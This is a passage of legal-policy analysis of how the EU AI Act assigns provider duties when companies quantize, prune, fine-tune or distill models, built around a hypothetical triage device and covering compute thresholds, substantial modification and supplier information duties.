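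As a rule of thumb, training a large language model of the usual design takes six operations per parameter for each training token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The model in the running example has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is about seven times the threshold, and the model generates text, so it counts as general-purpose.

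A company choosing a small model for a phone or a car can't tell from the parameter count whether these rules apply. The Commission's annex includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that falls below the threshold because its training took only 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another model has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, because training it on 36 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

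### The one-third line

The Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, a term the Act reserves for risks from the most advanced models. The Commission uses computation as the indicator, and expects such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the amount used to train the original model.

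A modifier often doesn't know how much computation the original model took. If it can't find out or estimate the amount, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. In the running example, the developer has published the number of tokens, so the cutoff is 2.4 × 10²³. If the developer had kept that number secret, the cutoff would have been about a seventh of that, so a developer's secrecy can make its customers more likely to become providers.

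The table compares each adaptation with the line of 2.4 × 10²³.

| Step | Calculation | Operations | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, calibrated on 1 million tokens | 2 × 8 billion × 1 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | one 15-millionth |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | one 50,000th |
| Pruning to 6 billion parameters, then retraining on 100 billion tokens with the original as teacher | (6 × 6 billion + 2 × 8 billion) × 100 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹ | about one 46th |

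Calibration only runs the model, so its multiplier is 2 rather than 6. It may not count at all, because for models of this class the Commission counts computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. The pruning figure includes running the original model as a teacher, and the guidelines aren't clear on whether that counts. Excluding the teacher's computation would lower the total to 3.6 × 10²¹. Either way, the retraining took less than 1 percent of the original's training computation. The app integrator would have to fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a third of the number the developer used. Even the fallback threshold is more than six times the pruning total.

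Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines leave open whether repeated modifications are counted together, and advises companies to keep a running total. This makes no difference in the running example, since all three steps together take less than 1 percent of the original computation.

A company whose changes made it a provider would not take over all the original developer's duties. It would have to document its own changes, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data it added, and appoint an EU representative if it was based outside the EU. The documentation covers testing and evaluation results, but for ordinary general-purpose models the Act does not set a level of safety that those results must meet.

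### Who made the change, and under whose name

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third line never applies to the original developer. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, including work a contractor does on the developer's behalf. If a developer commissions a chip vendor to produce 4-bit files, those files are part of the developer's model, and any documentation the developer must provide has to account for them. If the vendor makes identical files on its own initiative, it is a downstream modifier far below the line and has no obligations as a model provider.

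A company can also become a provider without training anything. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly and unequivocally rules out use of its model on the EU market, including inside products. A carmaker that builds the model into a car and sells the car in the EU becomes the model's provider. The limit on a modifier's duties may not help the carmaker, because it didn't become a provider by modifying the model, so it could have to document a training process it never saw.

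It is less clear whether rebranding a modified model makes a company its provider. Orrick suggests that a company which markets a modified model under its own name may become the provider, however small the change. It bases this on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. But the Commission also wrote that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the modification brings a significant change, which seems to exclude rebranding alone. A phone maker that sells a lightly tuned model under its own brand therefore can't be sure whether it would count as the provider.

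### Why the Commission measures effort

The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but chose it because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Computation also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number. The Commission expects heavy retraining to involve a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright policy and the training summary. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. With a fixed threshold, a company fine-tuning a large model would reach it with less data than one fine-tuning a small model.

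The rule also reduces the burden on small firms. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Before fine-tuning a model for triage, a hospital supplier can work out in a few minutes whether it would become a provider, without hiring an evaluator.

The rule's weakness is that changes requiring little computation can have large effects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) draws on work by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of these methods raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for the original training. If these findings hold, a company can change a model's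 capabilities significantly while staying far below the one-third threshold.

The amount of computation used to change a model is an even worse guide to whether the change made it less safe. The 4-bit methods that caused the largest drops in refusals in Kadadekar's results involve almost no training, so counting operations can't distinguish them from methods that did little harm.

Replacing the indicator with a better measure of the same thing would not fully solve this problem. The Commission's test covers generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can be as general and capable as before, and systemic risk is a category for the most advanced models, which rarely fit on a phone. On a natural reading of the test, an adapted model could lose most of its refusals without the company that modified it becoming its provider, even if the loss could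 be measured perfectly.

A defender of the rule can reply that provider status is the wrong way to catch such losses. An ordinary model provider's duties are mostly about documentation, so extending them to every company that quantizes a model would create a lot of paperwork without requiring anyone to make the result safe. A safety obligation would fit more naturally among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This is a good argument against lowering the threshold, but only if those requirements cover the device, and they may not cover a phone assistant that has no high-risk use.

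### Measuring behavior instead

The Commission's research center published a study of the main alternative. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose comparing what the original and modified models do. They list pruning and quantization among the changes that affect behavior. Their table of possible measures marks the amount of computation as not applicable to quantization.

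They describe two ways to make the comparison. One is to score both models on four broad abilities, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and add up the differences. If a 4-bit version falls from 5 to 4 on one ability and from 3 to 2.5 on another, the distance is 1.5. The other is to compare individual answers to multiple-choice questions and correct for the agreement expected by chance:

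score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a model and its quantized version each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65 percent of the questions. If the original and its quantized version agree on 95 percent, the score is (0.95 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. The score is below 1 because some answers changed, even though accuracy did not.

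Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the comparison of abilities because breadth defines a general-purpose model. For adapted models on devices, the comparison of answers seems more useful, since it can detect changes that averages hide. Neither comparison is designed to measure refusals or bias. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adding a model's tendencies to its profile of abilities but leave this for later work. Multiple-choice questions would also miss the stereotypes that Ferrara found in open-ended answers.

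Any behavioral test also needs a threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers. A company would learn whether it was a provider only after adapting and testing the model. To reduce the burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to find out whether something easy to record, such as bit width, predicts the change in abilities. Bit width might predict that change, but it has not reliably predicted safety regressions.

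Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep a computing threshold, as in the Commission's approach, but combine it with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that the modification introduces or increases. This could catch a dangerous change that takes little computing, although two companies might scan the same model and reach different conclusions. They would also have the developer test the base model under standard conditions and the modifier test the adapted model in its intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, an investigator can run the same input through both models and see which produces the harmful answer.

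Williams and colleagues list several possible criteria. Under one, a modifier would take on duties only if the conditions assumed in the developer's safety case no longer held. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In principle this criterion suits quantization well, since a developer could state which number formats its evidence covers. But it depends on the developer having written a safety case, which the Act doesn't require for ordinary general-purpose models.

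Sun and colleagues propose a clearer definition of a model, based on its parameters and architecture. It helps to tell whether a company has modified the model or only the system around it. But nearly every adaptation changes the parameters, so the definition can't distinguish a trivial change from one that creates a new model.

### Is a distilled model a modification or a new model?

The guidelines don't settle whether a downstream company that distills a model becomes a provider. The Commission mentions distillation and quantization as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but it resolves the difficulty only for the original developer, whose later versions count as the same model. Pacchiardi and colleagues list distillation as a kind of fine-tuning, while Hacker and Holweg rank it as the deepest form of customization and describe it as a way to build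 new foundation models.

Whether a distilled model counts as a modification or a new model can determine who is a provider. A hardware maker might train a 2-billion-parameter student model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, using the model in the running example as the teacher. This training takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations. If the student is a modification, that is half of the one-third threshold, and the hardware maker has no provider duties. If the student is a new model, it exceeds the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models, and the hardware maker has the full duties of a provider.

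The second answer seems better for a student that starts with fresh weights, because such a student contains none of the original's parameters. The pruned model in the running example is more naturally a modification, because the hardware maker starts from the original's weights and uses the teacher only to repair the damage from pruning. Many commercial cases will fall between these two.

The Commission also does not count the computation used to train the teacher toward the student's total. A small student can therefore stay far below the systemic-risk threshold even if its teacher was one of the most advanced models available.

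### What the original developer still owes

A provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their systems, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. The documentation must stay up to date throughout the model's life. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes the aim as safe integration by downstream companies, which need to know the model's capabilities and limits.

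The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require a recall, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, where an app integrator could complain if it didn't receive the information the Act entitles it to.

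Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks throughout its life, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times as many as in the running example. A company that modifies such a model enough to cross the one-third threshold takes on these duties too, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should anticipate at least some smaller changes, such as fine-tuning that uses little compute, but the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

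The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance, deals with model changes mainly through documentation. Signatories promise to update their documentation when relevant information changes, including for updated versions of the same model. Developers that don't sign can expect more questions from the AI Office, including about modifications made during the model's life.

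None of this clearly covers a change that another company makes below the one-third line. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, since somebody has to keep the documentation accurate. The original provider would find that hard to do, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell it about their changes. Orrick therefore recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes, allow audits and reimburse fines. Orrick's inference also fits poorly with the guidelines, which treat later work by the original provider or on its behalf as part of the model's life, but put changes by others under the separate rules for modifiers. A more likely reading is that nobody has to document these changes as a model provider.

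### What the open-source exemption removes

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from two of the four duties, the technical documentation and the information for downstream companies, and don't need an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and can't charge for any of this. A license doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate license. The developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. An app integrator therefore gets some information even from an exempt developer, but it describes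 the model as released, not the 4-bit version on the device.

The exemption also makes Orrick's contractual solution difficult. A developer whose license restricted modification, or demanded payment for it, would lose its exempt status. But the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas where the model would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer might be able to rule out driving, for example. It is uncertain whether it could instead allow driving on condition that the carmaker reports its changes and test results.

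If the developer in the running example qualifies for the exemption, it doesn't have to document even its own model for the companies downstream. The chip vendor, the hardware maker and the app integrator all fall below the one-third threshold, so the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't require anyone to test the version in the triage device or the car, or even to record how it differs from the original. Any such duty would have to come from the rules for the finished product.

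## When changing a high-risk system makes a company its provider

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to finished products, so they cover the compressed model on the device, however little computation the compression took. Before the system is sold, its provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A company that changes the system after it goes on sale can take over these duties from the original provider. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its AI does and what happens when it fails.

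### Which functions on a device are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, in eight areas that include employment, education and law enforcement. Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is an Annex I product or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component", but by less than it may seem. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on what its provider intends it to do, so a feature meant only for convenience doesn't have one. But a component could already qualify separately if its failure would be dangerous, and Article 6 now confirms that a system counts if its failure would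 endanger health and safety, whatever its provider calls it. That rule doesn't mention property, so a convenience feature that could damage only property may now fall outside the definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate dangerous failure with a household gas appliance. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient has no safety function, but it is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not, because its failure would leave people cold or raise their bill. Lane assistance in a car is also a safety component, even if the provider sells it as a comfort feature, because unexpected steering could cause a collision. In the draft, failure includes false negatives, false positives, timing errors and drifting performance. Compression can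 introduce several of these. The draft isn't binding and predates the July amendment, but its examples probably remain good guidance because it interpreted "safety function" in nearly the words the legislators adopted.

The triage device's classification as high-risk probably doesn't depend on the safety-component definition. If its software is itself a medical device that needs a notified body, it meets both conditions. Annex III also lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems, so a version for emergency departments could be high-risk because of its use too. Under the amendment, the provider would then follow the medical device procedure, but the high-risk duties could begin on 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than for other medical devices.

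The EU's radio equipment law, which is listed in Annex I, covers phones but lets a manufacturer assess a phone's safety without a notified body. Under the amendment, an assessment required only because of radio interference doesn't count. A phone assistant therefore fails the second condition even if its mistakes could hurt someone, and it is high-risk only if its purpose appears in Annex III. Otherwise, the high-risk rules don't require anyone to check whether compression has removed most of its refusals.

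The driving function is almost certainly a safety component, as the lane assistance example suggests. But vehicle approval law is in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to Section B products. Article 25, which transfers provider status, is not one of them, so it doesn't determine who is responsible for a compressed model in a car.

The draft interprets the assessment condition broadly. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonized standards, the official technical standards for complying with EU law. Under the draft, AI in such a product can still be high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's update, calls this reading expansive. Under the July amendment, manufacturers can still avoid the notified body, but only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover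 all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Few manufacturers could do so yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by its research service in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared.

### Compression before the first assessment

In the running example, the chip vendor quantizes the model, the hardware maker removes layers and the app integrator fine-tunes it, all before anyone sells a triage device. They are changing a general-purpose model that has no medical purpose and has never had a conformity assessment. No high-risk system exists yet, so none of these companies is modifying one.

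The company that markets the finished device under its own name is its provider. It must show that the model actually in the device, with 4-bit weights and 24 layers, meets the requirements. The developer's test results for the 16-bit original may help explain how the model works, but they can't establish how the finished version performs. The provider has this duty even if another company compressed the model and the provider has never seen the original weights.

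It can still be unclear which company is the provider when several contribute to a product. Suppose the app integrator sells its triage software to the hardware maker, which builds it into a device and puts its own brand on the case. Under Article 25(3) of the AI Act, if an AI system is a safety component of a product covered by the Section A laws, the product manufacturer counts as the provider when the system goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name. The same applies if the system goes into service under that name after the product is on sale, for example when a software update adds an AI function. The European Commission's draft also says that a system can be high-risk even if it arrives as an update, an add-on or a remote service.

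Article 25(3) covers only safety components. If the triage software is itself a medical device, and the app integrator sells it under its own name to run on another company's hardware, the integrator is the provider. Companies can settle in advance which of them will be the provider by deciding whose name each product is sold under.

### How another company takes over

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, user organization or other third party can become the provider of a system already on the market in three ways. The simplest is rebranding. A medical supplier that buys triage devices and puts its own name on them becomes their provider even if it leaves the model's weights unchanged, unless the companies have agreed by contract to allocate the duties differently. For general-purpose models, by contrast, it is uncertain whether rebranding alone has any effect.

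A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. For example, a hospital's IT department might install a smaller model on its triage devices to make them respond faster. If that counts as a substantial modification, the hospital becomes a provider, with the duties of a manufacturer. If the hospital only installs an update released by the original provider, the change counts as the original provider's.

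The last way a company can become the provider is by changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The new use in recruitment is enough, even if the chat system doesn't change technically. Similarly, a software company could become the provider of a high-risk system by marketing a phone maker's general assistant to clinics for triage.

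Everyday use is harder to classify. CERRE describes staff who use a general assistant to summarize applicants' CVs but still rank the applicants themselves. A nurse might ask a phone assistant to summarize a patient's symptoms. If such use counted as changing the system's purpose, many employers and hospitals would become providers without realizing it.

The way the original seller presents a system may already make it high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A phone maker whose advertisements showed its assistant sorting patients by urgency could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system before any clinic bought it.

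When another company becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the first provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". If a hospital substantially modifies 200 devices, it becomes the provider of those 200, and the original company remains the provider of the unmodified ones. The original company also has to help the hospital with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

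### What the definition requires

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after it reaches the market or goes into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. This definition differs from the one in product liability law. It also does not depend on the amount of computation, which is the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models.

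The definition refers to the system, not just the model, so a company can make a substantial modification without changing the weights, for instance by storing the key-value cache at lower precision or removing an output filter. CERRE would also include organizational changes, such as changing how humans oversee the system.

Planning is the provider's main protection. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. A model compressed in a laboratory doesn't learn in this sense, but the general definition of a substantial change also exempts changes the provider foresaw or planned. CERRE notes that changes to systems that keep learning must also stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. The same condition makes sense for compression, because if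 the plan allowed any result, the provider would not have assessed anything.

The words "compliance is affected" are less clear than "compliance is reduced" would have been, because a smaller model that is more accurate could arguably affect compliance too. CERRE calls the definition direction-neutral, but it is referring to changes that take a system out of the high-risk class.

A change of purpose can be easier to identify than a change in compliance, because the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. Suppose the provider compresses the triage model to run on cheap phones, then offers it to patients at home. If the original assessment covered only clinics, this is a new purpose, even though the compressed model might give exactly the same answers, because no nurse would be there to question them.

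A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment even if the original provider makes the change. For the triage device, the AI Act's requirements form part of the medical device assessment, so a notified body would normally examine them.

Providers that sell devices before August 2028 lose their exemption if they make a significant design change. This test is worded differently and has no exception for planned changes. The devices may also never have been assessed under the AI Act, so there would be no initial assessment that could have included the plan. A company that launches its triage device in 2027 and intends to switch to 4 bits in 2029 can't safely assume that writing down the plan will preserve the exemption.

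The transfer rule could still change for medical devices, because European Union legislators allowed the Commission to relax Article 25, among other provisions, for Section A products.

### Help from other product laws

The idea of a substantial modification comes from general EU product law, so comparable definitions can help interpret it. CERRE draws on the Blue Guide, the Machinery Regulation (which applies from January 2027), and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements.

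| Source | What makes a change substantial | Effect of planning |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | It affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the assessed purpose | No substantial modification if the initial conformity assessment foresaw or planned the change |
| Blue Guide | It changes the original performance, purpose or type, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk | No substantial modification if the initial risk assessment foresaw the change |
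| Machinery Regulation | It creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires new protective measures | No substantial modification if the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change |
| Cyber Resilience Act | It affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or changes the assessed purpose | The definition has no exception, but draft guidance considers whether the original risk assessment anticipated the risks |

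Under the Blue Guide and the Machinery Regulation, whether a change is substantial depends on whether it increases risk or creates a new kind of hazard. If courts interpreted the AI Act in the same way, an update that made the triage device more accurate for every group of patients would not be a substantial modification. The AI Act's recitals give this reading some support, because they link the Act's rule to this wider body of law. But the legislators didn't include "increased risk" in Article 3(23), and the Blue Guide isn't binding.

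Under the Blue Guide, a software update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance. When a modification requires a new assessment, the manufacturer need not repeat tests of anything the change doesn't affect. After compression, a provider could probably reuse its evidence about the battery and the screen, but it would have a harder time reusing tests of the model's answers, because a small change to the weights can alter any of them.

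The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical help for manufacturers under that law. CERRE describes draft guidance that assesses software updates by whether they create new routes of attack, make new attack scenarios possible, or change the likelihood or impact of known risks. The guidance gives examples of updates that cross the threshold and updates that don't. CERRE finds this method more useful for the AI Act than the thresholds themselves. A compressed triage model might miss more heart attacks while being no less secure, so it could pass a cybersecurity test.

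For the triage device, medical device law may offer the closest comparison. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national medical device authorities, has published a flowchart with examples of significant and insignificant software changes. The group wrote it to determine when older devices lose a transitional exemption, so it doesn't settle the AI Act question, but the device's provider may already know this kind of analysis.

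### Testing the rule on the triage device

Suppose the triage device has passed its first conformity assessment with a 16-bit model, and a smaller model now arrives as an update.

A planned switch to 4 bits is not a substantial modification if the provider tested the exact 4-bit version as part of the initial assessment and documented the switch. The case is less clear if the provider documented only that it might later quantize the model. Kaya and Kadadekar found that two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave very differently, so a useful plan would specify the quantization method, the software, the calibration data and the minimum results the new version must achieve.

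The choice of minimum results can decide whether a bad update counts as planned. Imagine a test with 1,000 urgent cases, 100 of them patients with dark skin:

| | All urgent cases detected | Cases detected among patients with dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 960 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| 4-bit model | 955 of 1,000 | 86 of 100 |
| Minimum in the plan | 950 of 1,000 | 92 of 100 |

The 4-bit model meets the overall minimum but not the minimum for patients with dark skin, so the provider's plan doesn't cover this update. If the provider had set only an overall minimum, it could argue that the plan covered the update, even though the device now misses 14 of these patients instead of 5.

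A planned update to one AI system can also cause problems in another that uses its output. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update that improves the ratings for elderly patients and stays within the provider's plan is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But the alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody changed it, because the distribution of ratings it receives differs from the one its provider tested. An update to a triage device could have the same effect on a hospital queueing system that uses its scores.

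If an update switches the model from 16 bits to 4 after sale and outside the plan, the only remaining question is whether it affects compliance or purpose. Two interpretations are plausible. On the strict one, the switch affects compliance simply because the technical documentation still describes a 16-bit model and is now wrong. On the more lenient one, the provider can correct the documentation, and only a meaningful change in accuracy, robustness or another requirement counts.

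The lenient interpretation fits the Blue Guide better, since the guide allows maintenance updates to software. It also avoids a full assessment for every harmless correction. But it only works if the provider tests the compressed version thoroughly enough to know that nothing important has changed. Measuring overall accuracy is not enough, because it can stay almost the same while errors shift to one group of patients. The definition doesn't specify how much testing is required.

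**Removing layers.** An unplanned removal of 8 of the 32 layers is very likely to be a substantial modification, although Article 3(23) does not automatically treat architectural changes that way. CERRE lists such changes among those that may alter a system's risks. In the UNICOMP comparison, a Llama model that lost half its layers kept most of its knowledge score but less than half of its reasoning score. A triage device has to combine symptoms, so a similar loss could well affect its accuracy. The provider could try to show that its smaller cut had no such effect, but it would need much of the evidence required for a new assessment.

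**Replacing the base model.** CERRE discusses a supplier that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer one, significantly changing the system's accuracy. In CERRE's view, whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. If the provider of the triage device replaced one 8-billion-parameter model with another, its clinical results would be for a model the device no longer uses. Unless the initial assessment included a plan for the change, it would be hard to defend as routine, even if the newer model scored better on general benchmarks.

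It is debatable whether a provider can plan such a replacement before the new model exists. The provider could set out tests that any future model would have to pass. A strict authority might reply that nobody can foresee the risks of an unknown model, especially if it fails in ways the old tests weren't designed to find. A plan limited to later versions from the same developer would be easier to justify, but might still be rejected.

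**Many small updates.** Suppose the provider releases a series of compressed versions, each detecting 0.4 percentage points fewer urgent cases than the one before. If a loss of up to one point is acceptable, every update passes when the provider compares it with its predecessor. But after three updates, the device is 1.2 points worse than the version initially assessed.

Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, which supports comparing each version with the one originally assessed. But the definition also refers to "a change", and a provider could argue that each update is a separate change. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check, as a backstop, of whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial change. It acknowledges that this would add work. For compressed models the extra work could be modest, because a provider that keeps the original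 version and its test set can run the comparison again.

### Trying out a smaller model in real clinics

A provider that wants to know whether compression has affected compliance can run the smaller model on stored cases. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, such as sending the 4-bit model to half of the clinics to compare its advice with the old version's. CERRE warns that such a trial could count either as development work or as supplying a modified system. If it counts as supplying a modified system, the provider might need a new conformity assessment before the trial could show whether one was necessary.

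The July amendment gives the provider of a triage device another option by extending the AI Act's procedure for real-world testing to products under the Section A laws. The provider needs a testing plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and participants' informed consent. This is slower than an ordinary software trial, but it lets the provider measure a regression on real patients under agreed safeguards.

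### A vague threshold, and how companies could exploit it

Critics of the rule mainly object that companies can't tell in advance when an update stops being routine. CERRE points out that companies often retrain models on fresh data, adjust settings and replace components, and that any of these may change a system's risks. A company that fears a new assessment might keep using an outdated model, while a less cautious one might classify almost every change as maintenance.

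CERRE also describes how a provider can strategically define the initial assessment broadly so that fewer later changes count as substantial. This can be useful safety work rather than avoidance. For example, a provider that tests three compressed versions before launch can respond quickly if one of them causes trouble. But a broad assessment becomes a loophole when it covers a whole category of changes, such as "model optimization", without evidence about any particular version.

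The definition also gives providers a less obvious incentive to test less. Under the lenient interpretation, an unplanned update is substantial only if it affects compliance or purpose, and a provider that measures only average accuracy is less likely to discover an effect on compliance. The provider must monitor the system after sale, which gives some protection, but by then patients are already using the compressed model.

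CERRE proposes that the Commission's guidance set out general criteria based on whether a change creates new functions with new or greater risks, or significantly affects the system's performance or qualities such as bias and robustness. The guidance would also describe the kinds of technical and organizational changes that are likely to matter, and give examples of changes that do and don't qualify. Where possible, it would include numerical thresholds to make the results more predictable.

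For compressed models, the criteria are more promising than lists of techniques, because the technique alone doesn't predict the effect on safety. CERRE's list of model changes includes fine-tuning, distillation and architectural modifications but not quantization. A list of examples could still work if each example included test results as well as the technique. One example might be an unplanned 4-bit update whose accuracy for each patient group stays within a stated margin.

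CERRE wants routine changes to generally stay outside the regime, so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. This would benefit companies that update their products frequently. The backstop for accumulated changes would partly offset that advantage, but CERRE only suggests considering it. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the members that supported or contributed to the research series, although CERRE says the views are the author's own.

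The Commission promised guidance on this subject for 2026. Its list, as copied by the Cypriot organization EOC in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Neither seems to have been published by early December 2026. The Commission's May draft describes the value-chain guidelines as still in preparation. At the end of July, Mayer Brown (2026) listed the high-risk classification guidelines only as a draft, and there is no sign of a final version since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) doesn't mention new guidelines on substantial modification, though it covers only recent events up to 24 November.

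The delay matters most to companies now preparing products for August 2028. They have to decide which compressed versions to include in their first assessment before they know how specific a plan must be. The underlying product law may also change, because the EU is revising the general framework from which the AI Act took the concept. A provider that tests each version it expects to ship and records the results by patient group would be well placed under any likely interpretation, but it might pay for tests that the final guidance doesn't require.

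## What model developers and chip vendors owe the responsible provider

A provider that tests every compressed version by patient group still depends on the chip vendor and the model developer for information. The chip vendor may be the only one that knows which samples its software used to choose the rounding scales, and the model developer may already know where the original model fails. Article 25 of the AI Act has two rules about what such companies must share. Article 25(2) applies when one company takes over another's AI system, and Article 25(4) applies to suppliers of a high-risk system. European Union legislators rewrote both rules in July 2026.

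In the running example, nearly everything the responsible provider is owed depends on the supplier rule, because the developer released a model rather than a system and nobody took over a finished product. Both rules take effect with the other high-risk requirements. Neither applies directly to the driving function, so a carmaker has to get the same information through contracts and industry standards.

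### Taking over another company's system

A software company that markets a phone maker's general assistant to clinics for triage becomes a provider, and Article 25(2) requires the phone maker to cooperate closely with it. The Act already required the phone maker to give the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. The July amendment adds that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access", for example for testing and validation.

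The new provider may get less from these duties than it hopes. The assistant was not high-risk when the phone maker sold it, so the phone maker may never have written the required documentation, and the amendment doesn't say whether it must now do so. The phone maker also has to disclose only the failure modes it knows about, so the less it tests, the less it has to disclose. If it quantized the assistant and then checked only answer quality, for example, it may not know that the assistant now refuses less often.

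Technical access could partly make up for this, because the new provider could ask to run the uncompressed assistant and the 4-bit one on the same stored cases. But "targeted" suggests access for a particular test, not a copy of everything. Article 25(5), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also preserves trade secret protection.

The phone maker can avoid these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. CERRE points out that the Act leaves open what form this statement must take and whether technical safeguards must support it. The opt-out also seems to cover only systems that aren't yet high-risk. A triage device is already high-risk, so if a hospital substantially modifies one, the original maker probably can't refuse to help.

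The opt-out is awkwardly drafted. Its wording is "this paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also ends the original company's status as provider. On a literal reading, a company that ruled out high-risk use might keep that status. The rest of the sentence covers only cooperation and documentation, so legislators probably meant to remove just those duties.

### The written agreement with suppliers

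Article 25(4) covers any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for use in a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The amendment added AI models to the list, making their coverage explicit. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) had already read "components" as including models.

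Third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source license don't need such an agreement, unless they are offering a general-purpose model. If the model in the running example is open-source, the rules for general-purpose models don't require its developer to give downstream companies technical information, but Article 25(4) still requires the developer to have an agreement with the provider of a high-risk system.

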